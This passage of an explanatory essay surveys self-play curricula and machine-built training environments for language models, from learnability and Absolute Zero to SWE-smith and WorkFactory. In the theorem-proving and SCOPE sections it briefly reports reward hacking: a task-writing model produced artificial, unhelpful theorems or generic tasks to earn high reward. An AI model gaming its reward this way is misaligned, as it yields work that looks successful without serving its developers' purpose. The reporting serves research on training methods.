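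Strictly, regret compares the learner with the best possible agent. Researchers rarely have such an agent, so Dennis and colleagues used a second agent that was still learning. If both agents fail a maze that a better agent could solve, their method, PAIRED, gives that maze the same reward as an impossible one.

### Learnability

Later methods estimated regret from the learner's own scores and predictions. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that two common estimates tracked the learner's success rate instead of its regret, so much of the training took place on levels the learner had already mastered.

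They replaced these estimates with a simpler measure called learnability. If p is the learner's pass rate on a task,

learnability = p(1 − p)

The first factor is the chance of a success to learn from, and the second is the room left for improvement. Learnability is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, at a pass rate of 0.05, rises to its maximum of 0.25 at 0.5, and falls back to 0.0475 at 0.95. By this measure, a task the learner passes half the time is about five times as useful as one it passes 5% or 95% of the time. The formula also gives the variance of a pass-or-fail score.

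With their method's default settings, the learner tries 5,000 random levels, and the algorithm keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of the training levels come from this set and half are new random ones, and the selection is repeated after every 50 training updates. This method beat the established ones on four kinds of navigation and puzzle task. Finding the useful levels takes many extra attempts, so Rutherford and colleagues were using computation in place of a person judging each level's difficulty. This was practical because their simulators were very fast, whereas a long attempt at an office task takes far more computation.

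### Absolute Zero

A language model can write the whole task, not just adjust the settings of a maze. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write programming problems and learn from solving them. They supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

The model first acts as the proposer. Its prompt includes some of its earlier problems and an instruction to write something different, and it produces a short program and an input. Python then runs the program twice. If the program finishes without errors, gives the same output both times and uses no forbidden software packages, the output becomes part of the answer key.

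For example, suppose the proposer writes a program that adds up a list of numbers and doubles the total, with the input [1, 2, 3]. Python returns 12. The system can turn programs like this into three kinds of problem:

- The model sees the program and the input, and must predict the output.
- The model sees the program and the output, and must find an input that produces it. Python would accept [6] here as well as the original list.
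- The model sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and must write the program. Python tests it on other pairs that the model hasn't seen.

The same model then attempts each problem several times as the solver, earning 1 point for a correct answer. The proposer earns nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and otherwise earns 1 minus the pass rate. Training updates the model on both roles, and valid problems go into the store of examples for later rounds.

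Zhao and colleagues describe this as rewarding moderate difficulty. The formula gives the highest reward for problems that the solver almost never gets right, but the solver makes only a few attempts at each problem. It usually fails every attempt at a very hard one, and then the proposer gets nothing. If the solver succeeds on each attempt with probability p, the proposer's average reward with n attempts is 1 − p − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows the result for eight attempts.

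| True pass rate | Learnability | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reward is highest at a pass rate of about 26%, so the proposer gets the most reward for problems somewhat harder than those that would maximize learnability alone.

Zhao and colleagues compared their models with others trained by RL on problems that people had collected. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on three coding tests and six mathematics tests. For each starting model, it includes the best competitor trained from it.

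| Starting model | Training problems | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 collected coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Self-written | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 collected mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-written | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

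In the headline result, a model trained on problems it wrote itself scored 50.4 and the best competitor scored 48.6, but the two started from different versions of Qwen. When both methods started from the coding version, self-written problems won by 6.1 points. When both started from the general version, collected problems won by 1.8. On a Llama model, collected problems raised the average by 4.5 points and self-written ones raised it by 3.2. Overall, the self-written problems were about as useful as tens of thousands of collected ones.

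Mathematics scores rose even though the training problems were all about code. Some of the rise may have little to do with the problems, since Qwen models can gain a lot on mathematics tests from training that doesn't reward correct answers. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver without training the proposer, the general Qwen model's average score fell by only 1.4 points. It fell by 3.0 points when the proposer no longer saw earlier problems, which suggests that variety in the problems mattered more than training the proposer to set their difficulty.

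Larger models gained more from the method. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. If this trend continued at much larger sizes, self-written problems would be a good way to use growing computation, but these models are all small.

### R-Zero and majority votes

Python can't check most mathematics questions written in ordinary language. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without any outside checker. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer is treated as correct.

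The Challenger's reward depends on how many answers agree with the most common one. The Challenger earns the full 1 point if five out of ten agree, 0.2 if nine agree and nothing if all ten do. It loses points for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The system then generates 8,000 questions, keeps those on which three to seven answers agree, and trains the Solver to give the majority answer.

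Three rounds of R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on mathematics tests from 42.6% to 49.1%, about the same as the 49.0% it reached when trained on human-labelled problems. Using R-Zero first and the labelled problems afterwards gave 51.3%, so the two kinds of data were partly complementary. But in the fourth round of R-Zero alone, the score dropped to 46.5%, and smaller models peaked earlier.

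Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check a sample of the majority answers and found that 79% were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Suppose the right answer to a question is 14, but five of the Solver's ten attempts give 12 and three give 14. Training then makes 12 more likely. The Solver becomes more consistent but less accurate, and its majority answers become the answer key for the next round. The problem is worse on harder questions, where the majority is wrong more often. Absolute Zero's solver can also make mistakes, but they don't enter the answer key, because the key comes from running the code in Python.

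Wrong answers may not be the only reason for the decline. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that R-Zero's repetition penalty compares questions only within one batch, so the Challenger can repeat questions from earlier rounds. The penalty also compares only the wording of questions. A question about how long a train takes to cover 300 miles and one about how long a pump takes to fill a tank are worded differently, but both require the same division. *R-Diverse* calls this a "diversity illusion" and proposes measuring the variety of skills the questions require.

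### Making self-play last longer

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that such systems stagnate because they stop producing new information that the model can learn, and that better reward formulas won't fix this. A system that ran much longer than its predecessors supports part of this argument. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave a model 3,323 theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof.

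For each theorem that the Solver hasn't yet proved, a second copy of the model, the Conjecturer, writes a simpler related one. The Solver attempts each theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs. A third copy, the Guide, scores the new theorem for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score. The difficulty score is zero if the Solver never proves the new theorem or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the pass rate. For example, a theorem proved in two of eight attempts has a difficulty score of 0.75, so the reward is 0.60 if the Guide's score is 0.8 and 0.075 if the Guide's score is 0.1.

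The Guide prevents a form of reward hacking. When Bailey and colleagues removed it, the Conjecturer increasingly wrote long, artificial theorems that were difficult but didn't help with the original ones. Eventually, over 80% of its theorems had conclusions joined by "or", a much higher share than in the original set. Keeping the Conjecturer fixed didn't work well either, because the Solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it wrote.

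With the Guide, the system took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the estimated ceiling of ordinary RL on the same theorems. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model could prove in four attempts at each. That comparison favors the small model, which had practised on those theorems throughout the run and got credit for any it had ever proved. The gain over ordinary RL is still important because both methods used the same human-supplied theorems. The system used extra computation to create intermediate tasks, which helped the model learn more from those theorems.

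Tasks without a program to check them need another kind of grader. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a system that writes tasks about documents and uses a fixed model to grade the answers with rubrics. Without checks on task quality, the Challenger, which writes the tasks, drifted towards generic ones that earned a high reward but had nothing to do with the documents.

A fixed grader also limits progress, since training stops helping once the grader can no longer tell better answers from worse ones. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained the grader along with the other models. This required pairs of answers in which one was probably better, without using the grader to decide which. *J-Zero* ranked the Solver's answer above the Challenger's, and an answer assembled from smaller subtasks above one the Solver wrote in a single try.

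The system kept improving for ten rounds, while R-Zero and another earlier method peaked after two. With a fixed grader, it levelled off after about three. An outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with only 21% of the subtask comparisons in the first round, but with roughly 70% to 80% later, when the Solver could handle the subtasks better. The other kind of pair was more reliable at the start, which may be why the early mistakes didn't ruin the training. Chu and colleagues tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether the method would help a much stronger model.

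### What people still supplied

The names "Absolute Zero" and "R-Zero" refer to the absence of collected training problems, not to the absence of human input.

| System | Starting model | Task format | Checker | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Untrained network | Courses with five obstacle settings | Simulator with a scoring formula | Courses the system had made |
| PAIRED | Untrained networks | Mazes with movable walls | Simulator | Human-designed mazes |
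| Absolute Zero | Pretrained Qwen or Llama | Programs, inputs and outputs | Python | Public coding and mathematics tests |
| R-Zero | Pretrained Qwen or Llama-based model | Mathematics questions | The Solver's majority answer | Public mathematics and reasoning tests |
| Self-guided theorem proving | Model already trained on Lean | Theorems related to 3,323 targets | Lean, plus the Guide | The target theorems |
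| J-Zero | Pretrained Qwen or Llama | Open-ended requests and questions | An existing reward model, trained further | Public tests |

Pretraining is by far the largest of these inputs. POET's walkers began with random weights, but a language model that proposes programming problems has already been trained on an enormous amount of code. This training makes it easy to start the process from a single trivial program, and it probably explains why stronger models benefited more.

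Some of the human work was less visible than a list of training problems. Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions by running the system for a long time, reading the theorems it produced and telling the Guide to give lower scores for the faults they found. They also used other models to remove theorems that were impossible to prove and to teach the Guide its output format. J-Zero started with a reward model that other developers had trained on preference data.

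Many related systems use material that people made for other purposes. *Dr. Zero* (2026) needs no human-written questions, but its models learn by using an external search system. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes other methods that start from documents or labelled examples. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) covers a method in which a model puts bugs into software and then learns to fix them. Each of these resources can support many tasks, so the human work per task is small.

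For programming and formal mathematics, people can supply a format and a checker once and use computation to produce the tasks. This comes close to meeting the most demanding test for "just scaling", because the human effort doesn't have to grow with the number of tasks. But it depends heavily on the checker. A model could easily write a thousand requests to draft a lease, each slightly harder than the last, but running Python code can't verify that a lease protects the tenant. Majority voting wouldn't catch a missing clause either if most of the model's drafts left it out.

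## Experiments with machine-built environments

An automatic curriculum selects the next task for a model, but the model also needs an environment in which to do it. Absolute Zero used Python, and the theorem-proving system used Lean. Office work has no ready-made equivalent, so for the price-to-earnings task Mercor had to supply the tools, the data, the starting state (the files and messages in place before work began) and the grader.

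Developers have automated the building of training environments in two ways. They adapt material that people made for other purposes, usually computer code, or they have models write new environments.

### Turning repositories into tasks

A code repository with tests already supplies most of an environment. For *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories. A coding agent had up to 100 steps to install each repository's software and run its tests. A researcher then checked the installation instructions.

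Next, SWE-smith breaks the working code. Suppose a shop's program gives a discount on orders above $100. SWE-smith might change "above" to "below", have a language model rewrite the whole function, or undo a programmer's past improvement. It then reruns the tests and keeps the bug only if at least one test that used to pass now fails. Of the candidate bugs, 50.1% met this condition. A language model can write a bug report for the task, and the programmers' tests grade the attempted fix.

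The dataset cost $1,360 and took one researcher about 20 hours, or $27 and 24 minutes of human time per thousand tasks. Earlier datasets had at most a few thousand tasks and often took hundreds of hours. But the 20 hours don't include the work of the programmers who wrote the software and its tests, which Yang and colleagues could use for free.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 5,016 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 33.4 percentage points to 40.2%, although they had excluded that test's repositories from training.

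They also compared kinds of bug by training a smaller model on 507 successful attempts to fix each kind. When they asked a language model directly for a bug, 56% of the results broke a test, compared with 35% when it rewrote a function without being asked for a bug. But the model trained on the deliberate bugs solved 5.7% of the test problems, compared with 8.8% for the one trained on rewritten functions. A method that more often produces bugs that break tests therefore doesn't necessarily produce better training tasks.

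Other developers start with a real bug and build an environment around it. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek collected millions of bug reports from GitHub, each paired with the change a programmer made in response. DeepSeek filtered these, and an agent then installed the software and ran the tests with and without the programmer's change. DeepSeek accepted an environment only if the change made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing test to fail. Tens of thousands of environments met this condition, and DeepSeek trained its model on 24,667 tasks of this kind.

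It is unclear whether artificial bugs are as useful as real ones. Trained on 500 successful attempts, Yang and colleagues' model scored 28.2% on SWE-bench Verified, about 8 points better than a model trained on SWE-Gym, a collection of real bugs, and 0.7 points better than one trained on R2E-Gym, for which models had written some of the bug reports and tests. The projects used different software to run their agents, which could explain part of the difference. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) used the same procedure for both SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, got a slightly better result from SWE-Gym even though it is much smaller, and concluded that real data is inherently more effective. In Yang and colleagues' own comparison, however, models trained on bugs made by simple edits to the code scored 8.6% and those trained on reversed versions of real changes scored 9.2%, a difference well within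 the margin of error.

### Writing a world from scratch

DeepSeek also had an agent write complete environments for tasks such as planning a trip. The agent collects data, such as hotels, restaurants and ticket prices, and stores it in a database. It writes tools for looking things up. Then it writes a simple task, a program that solves the task using only those tools, and a second program that checks the answer. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises one or both programs. It then makes the task harder, adding new tools if necessary.

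In one of these tasks, a traveller wants a three-day itinerary that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The price of the second night's hotel determines the traveller's meal budget for that day. Finding a suitable plan among all the combinations is hard, but a program can easily check a proposed plan against the database.

DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, leaving 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. This filter probably removed many good tasks along with faulty ones. A task that the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of passing the filter, and one that it solves 0.1% of the time has a 10% chance.

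RL on these written tasks alone substantially improved an early version of the model on three public tests of tool use. A version that DeepSeek trained with RL only on search and programming did not improve on those tests. The model therefore learned something from the written tasks that it had not learned from search and programming, although the two versions may have received different amounts of training.

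A language model can also simulate the software. Moonshot AI used tools simulated this way to train Kimi K2, one of its 2025 models. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system in which a model also simulates the user, who asks follow-up questions and changes the requirements. A model trained only on the resulting conversations scored 60 points on τ²-Bench, a test of customer service, without any RL dedicated to that skill.

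Simulated tools can cover services that are impractical to rebuild in code, such as a search engine, but their responses are sometimes wrong. In a test in *SynthTools* (2025), a simulator gave the same response as the real tool in 151 of 161 calls, or 94%. If errors were independent, a task with ten calls would have only a 54% chance of no errors. Most mismatches were minor, such as checking a password before the other inputs instead of after them.

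In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared simulated tools with tools written in code. They gave GPT-5 the names of 100 popular websites and had it invent 1,000 applications, such as shops and booking services, with ten tasks for each. GPT-5 then wrote a database, sample records, tools and checking code for each application. When a component failed to run, GPT-5 received the error message and tried again, up to five times. Each environment cost about $0.57.

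The researchers trained models with RL on 526 of these environments. They also trained models on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 simulating the responses. EnvScaler is a separate set of 191 coded environments that its developers generated from existing tasks. The table gives the results for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Calling functions (BFCLv3) | Customer service (τ²-Bench) | Real online tools (MCP-Universe) |
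|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| Tools simulated by GPT-5 | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| Agent World Model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

Training with coded tools gave better results than training with simulated ones on all three tests, though the trained model still failed almost nine in ten tasks with real online tools. A smaller model became much worse when trained on only 10 environments, but improved substantially with 100 and even more with 526.

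Claude 4.5 Sonnet inspected 100 of the environments that produced these gains. It found bugs in 83% of them and classified 11.5% of the tasks as impossible because of a bug. Because most bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs, many attempts never triggered them. During training, only about 4% of attempts ended in an error that the grader attributed to the environment.

### Building simulated offices

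Office tasks are harder to generate because their files have to be consistent with one another. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 112,686 tasks covering 612 occupations. Their system starts with work that someone might request and plans backwards from the finished document. For a comparison of four carton suppliers, for example, it works out that the user needs each supplier's total cost. The total depends on prices, delivery charges and expected demand, so the system puts these in the files and leaves the calculation to the model.

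Another model then tries the task and reports anything that makes it impossible. In this example, it found that one supplier's quotation didn't specify whether delivery was included. A repair model added a delivery charge of $0.15 per carton. A reviewer model checked that the repair hadn't removed or done any of the work the task was meant to require, and a fresh attempt tested the new version.

To measure the value of these steps, Zeng and colleagues built 5,000 tasks in each of three ways and fine-tuned the same Qwen model on another model's attempts at the tasks. GDPval-AA, the test in the last column, compares models' office work in pairs and gives each model a chess-style Elo rating.

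| How the system built the tasks | Tasks with contradictions between files | Tasks with a result that the files couldn't support | GDPval-AA rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning which files to include | 32.8% | 24.9% | 1245 |
| Also planning the information in each file | 25.7% | 6.9% | 1293 |
| Also testing and repairing the tasks | 4.8% | 3.3% | 1326 |

The total gain of 81 points means the last model would win about 61% of comparisons with the first. Fixing the environments helped, but the choice of teacher mattered more. In a separate comparison with 30,000 tasks, replacing the teacher model, GLM-5.3, with a weaker one lowered the student's rating by 235 points. Much of what the student learned evidently came from GLM-5.3, which had its own training data.

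Adding more tasks also brought rapidly diminishing returns. The first 5,000 tasks raised the model's rating from 879 to 1326, while going from 75,000 to 110,000 added 13 points. By then the model had reached 1565, not far below its teacher's 1646, so the teacher's ability may have limited it. Zeng and colleagues did not use RL, which might have improved the model further in the same environments.

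*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) describes WorkForge, which gives human experts a larger role. An expert writes a reusable blueprint for a kind of work, such as marking a class test, grouping the pupils' mistakes and preparing explanations. The blueprint lists the files this work needs and the decisions it involves. Software then finds different sets of real files on the web that fit the blueprint, extracts facts from them and writes a task and grader for each set.

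WorkForge produced 16,665 environments across 40 professional fields. When a model invented files for the same blueprints, the resulting collections were much tidier than the real ones, which contained 5.4 times as many files. Most of the relevant information in the invented collections was in a few easily identified documents, so a model would get less practice searching for it.

### Survival and cost

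| System | Output | Share that passed the system's checks | Generation cost per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 50,137 tasks | 50.1% of candidate bugs | $27 |
| Agent World Model | 10,000 tasks | 87–88% for each main component, before retries | $57 |
| GUI-Genesis | 1,118 tasks | 82.7% of environments | $270 |
| WorkFactory | 112,686 tasks | 99.5% after repairs, in a sample of 5,000 | About $1,500 |

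*GUI-GENESIS* (2026) describes a system that builds replicas of existing applications. The WorkFactory cost is estimated from 11.7 million tokens per attempted task and the prices Zeng and colleagues list for the model that built the tasks. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) needed far fewer tokens, at most 29,000 for each accepted environment, but it altered tasks that already worked.

The survival rates aren't comparable because the checks differ so much. WorkFactory repairs a faulty task up to three times before discarding it, while SWE-smith discards a bug that breaks no test. Agent World Model mostly checks that the code runs without an error, which is why so many bugs remained.

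At the usual prices, a thousand human-built tasks cost $200,000 to $2 million. Even WorkFactory's tasks cost less than a hundredth as much, so a laboratory could discard most of them and still save money.

### Comparisons with human-built tasks

The saving matters only if machine-built tasks train models nearly as well as expert-built ones. A fair test would train copies of one model on expert-built and machine-built offices with the same amount of computation. For now, the best available comparison for office work is between two separate projects. Mercor reported a gain of 11.2 percentage points for the open Chinese model trained on its 1,928 specialist-written tasks. On what appears to be the same test, training on WorkForge's environments raised the score of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters from 12.7% to 16.3%, a gain of 3.6 points.

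The specialists' tasks thus produced about three times the gain, though there were only about a ninth as many. That suggests their quality was higher, but Mercor also wrote the test, so its training tasks probably resembled the test more closely. The two projects also started from different models, and WorkForge used only fine-tuning. A smaller WorkForge model improved from 0.6% to 9.2%, but it started as a base model with little training in carrying out tasks, and some of its gain probably came from learning to do that.

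DeepSeek's report on a newer model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), makes the strongest claim for automated construction. DeepSeek used standard training algorithms and attributed "essentially all" of the gains from post-training, the stages after pretraining, to larger, more varied and more checkable collections of generated data and environments. Because the algorithms were standard, the gains probably didn't come from a better algorithm. But DeepSeek also found that scores rose as it spent more computation on RL, so the environments may not account for all of the gains.

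### Sutton and Javed's objection

In their conversation with Sequoia Capital, Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake", and Javed argued that people remain the bottleneck because they decide which synthetic data is good. When the interviewer, Sonya Huang, suggested that the data could be judged by whether it improved a model, Javed asked who would generate it if all the laboratories' engineers went on vacation. He said that to produce suitable training data for a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat, a laboratory would first need experts who understood the problem.

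Sutton's own objection comes from what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent's mind, partly because it contains many other agents. Any agent must therefore rely on rough approximations and keep learning so that they fit the part of the world it is in. A simulator is a small program that leaves out nearly everything. Sutton's examples of what it omits were the wear in a robot's motors and what another person is thinking.

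One reply is that models can validate environments themselves. WorkFactory's experiment supports this, since testing and repairing tasks removed most of the contradictions and improved the trained model. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), web-browsing models transferred better to other environments after training on generated websites that had passed verification than on unchecked ones.

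But these checks mostly establish that a world is consistent and its tasks are possible, not that it resembles the real one. For example, *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a system that turns technical documents into simulators, such as a chemical process whose settings the model can adjust. The system keeps a simulator only if a strategy based on the information available to the model does better than both doing nothing and acting at random. A simulator with false chemistry could pass this test, as long as careful experiments led to better results within it.

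Realism is easier to check when an original exists. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had models rewrite existing games and simulators to run much faster, then confirmed that the new versions behaved like the originals. Such rewrites had traditionally taken specialists months. A simulation of a lawyer's conversation with a worried client has no original program to be compared with.

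Some evidence also supports Huang's reply that training results can be used to choose among datasets. Yang and colleagues learned from training results that deliberate bugs made poor training data, without anyone judging the bugs one by one. However, different tests can favour different environments. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, EnvScaler produced the best customer-service score and the worst function-calling score. Somebody has to decide which test matters more, and people wrote most of the tests. Somebody would first have to devise a test for Javed's drone.

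Huang also pointed out that newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever they differed too much from real roads. He would rather have agents build simulators from their own experience and correct them as they learn. DeepSeek does part of this with people's help. Employees and outside partners use its latest model in their daily work and return records of that use, including failures. Software then simulates the tools they used and recreates the failures as training tasks. The simulator therefore includes some surprises from the real world, but only those that users encounter and report.

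### Where the human work went

People now spend less time writing individual tasks and more on the systems that produce and check them. DeepSeek has automated even part of that work by training its model to build tasks and rewarding it when they are difficult and free of serious faults. For programming tasks, separate agents design each task, set up the software, attempt the task, inspect the result and make repairs. When DeepSeek reuses a task in a new training run, the new attempts provide further evidence of any faults.

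For office work, the usual prices imply roughly 3,000 to 30,000 hours of expert time per thousand tasks. Generated tasks need far less, though most projects don't publish their developers' hours. If ten people each spent 500 hours building a system like WorkFactory, 112,686 tasks would take 5,000 hours, or about 44 hours per thousand. Doubling the output would nearly halve that figure, because the same software could make the additional tasks.

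A system like WorkForge also needs experts for each new kind of work. If a blueprint took 20 hours to write and supported 100 environments with one task each, a thousand tasks would need 200 hours of expert time. That is at most a fifteenth of the time needed to write the tasks individually, but the hours would still grow with the number of occupations.

Mistakes in this work also have larger effects. If a lawyer forgets a clause in one lease task, only that task is affected, but the same omission in a blueprint or an acceptance test could affect thousands of tasks. Quality control was already the main difficulty for Barber and Denain's interviewees, and it matters even more with automatic generation, which can repeat an error far faster than people can review the results.
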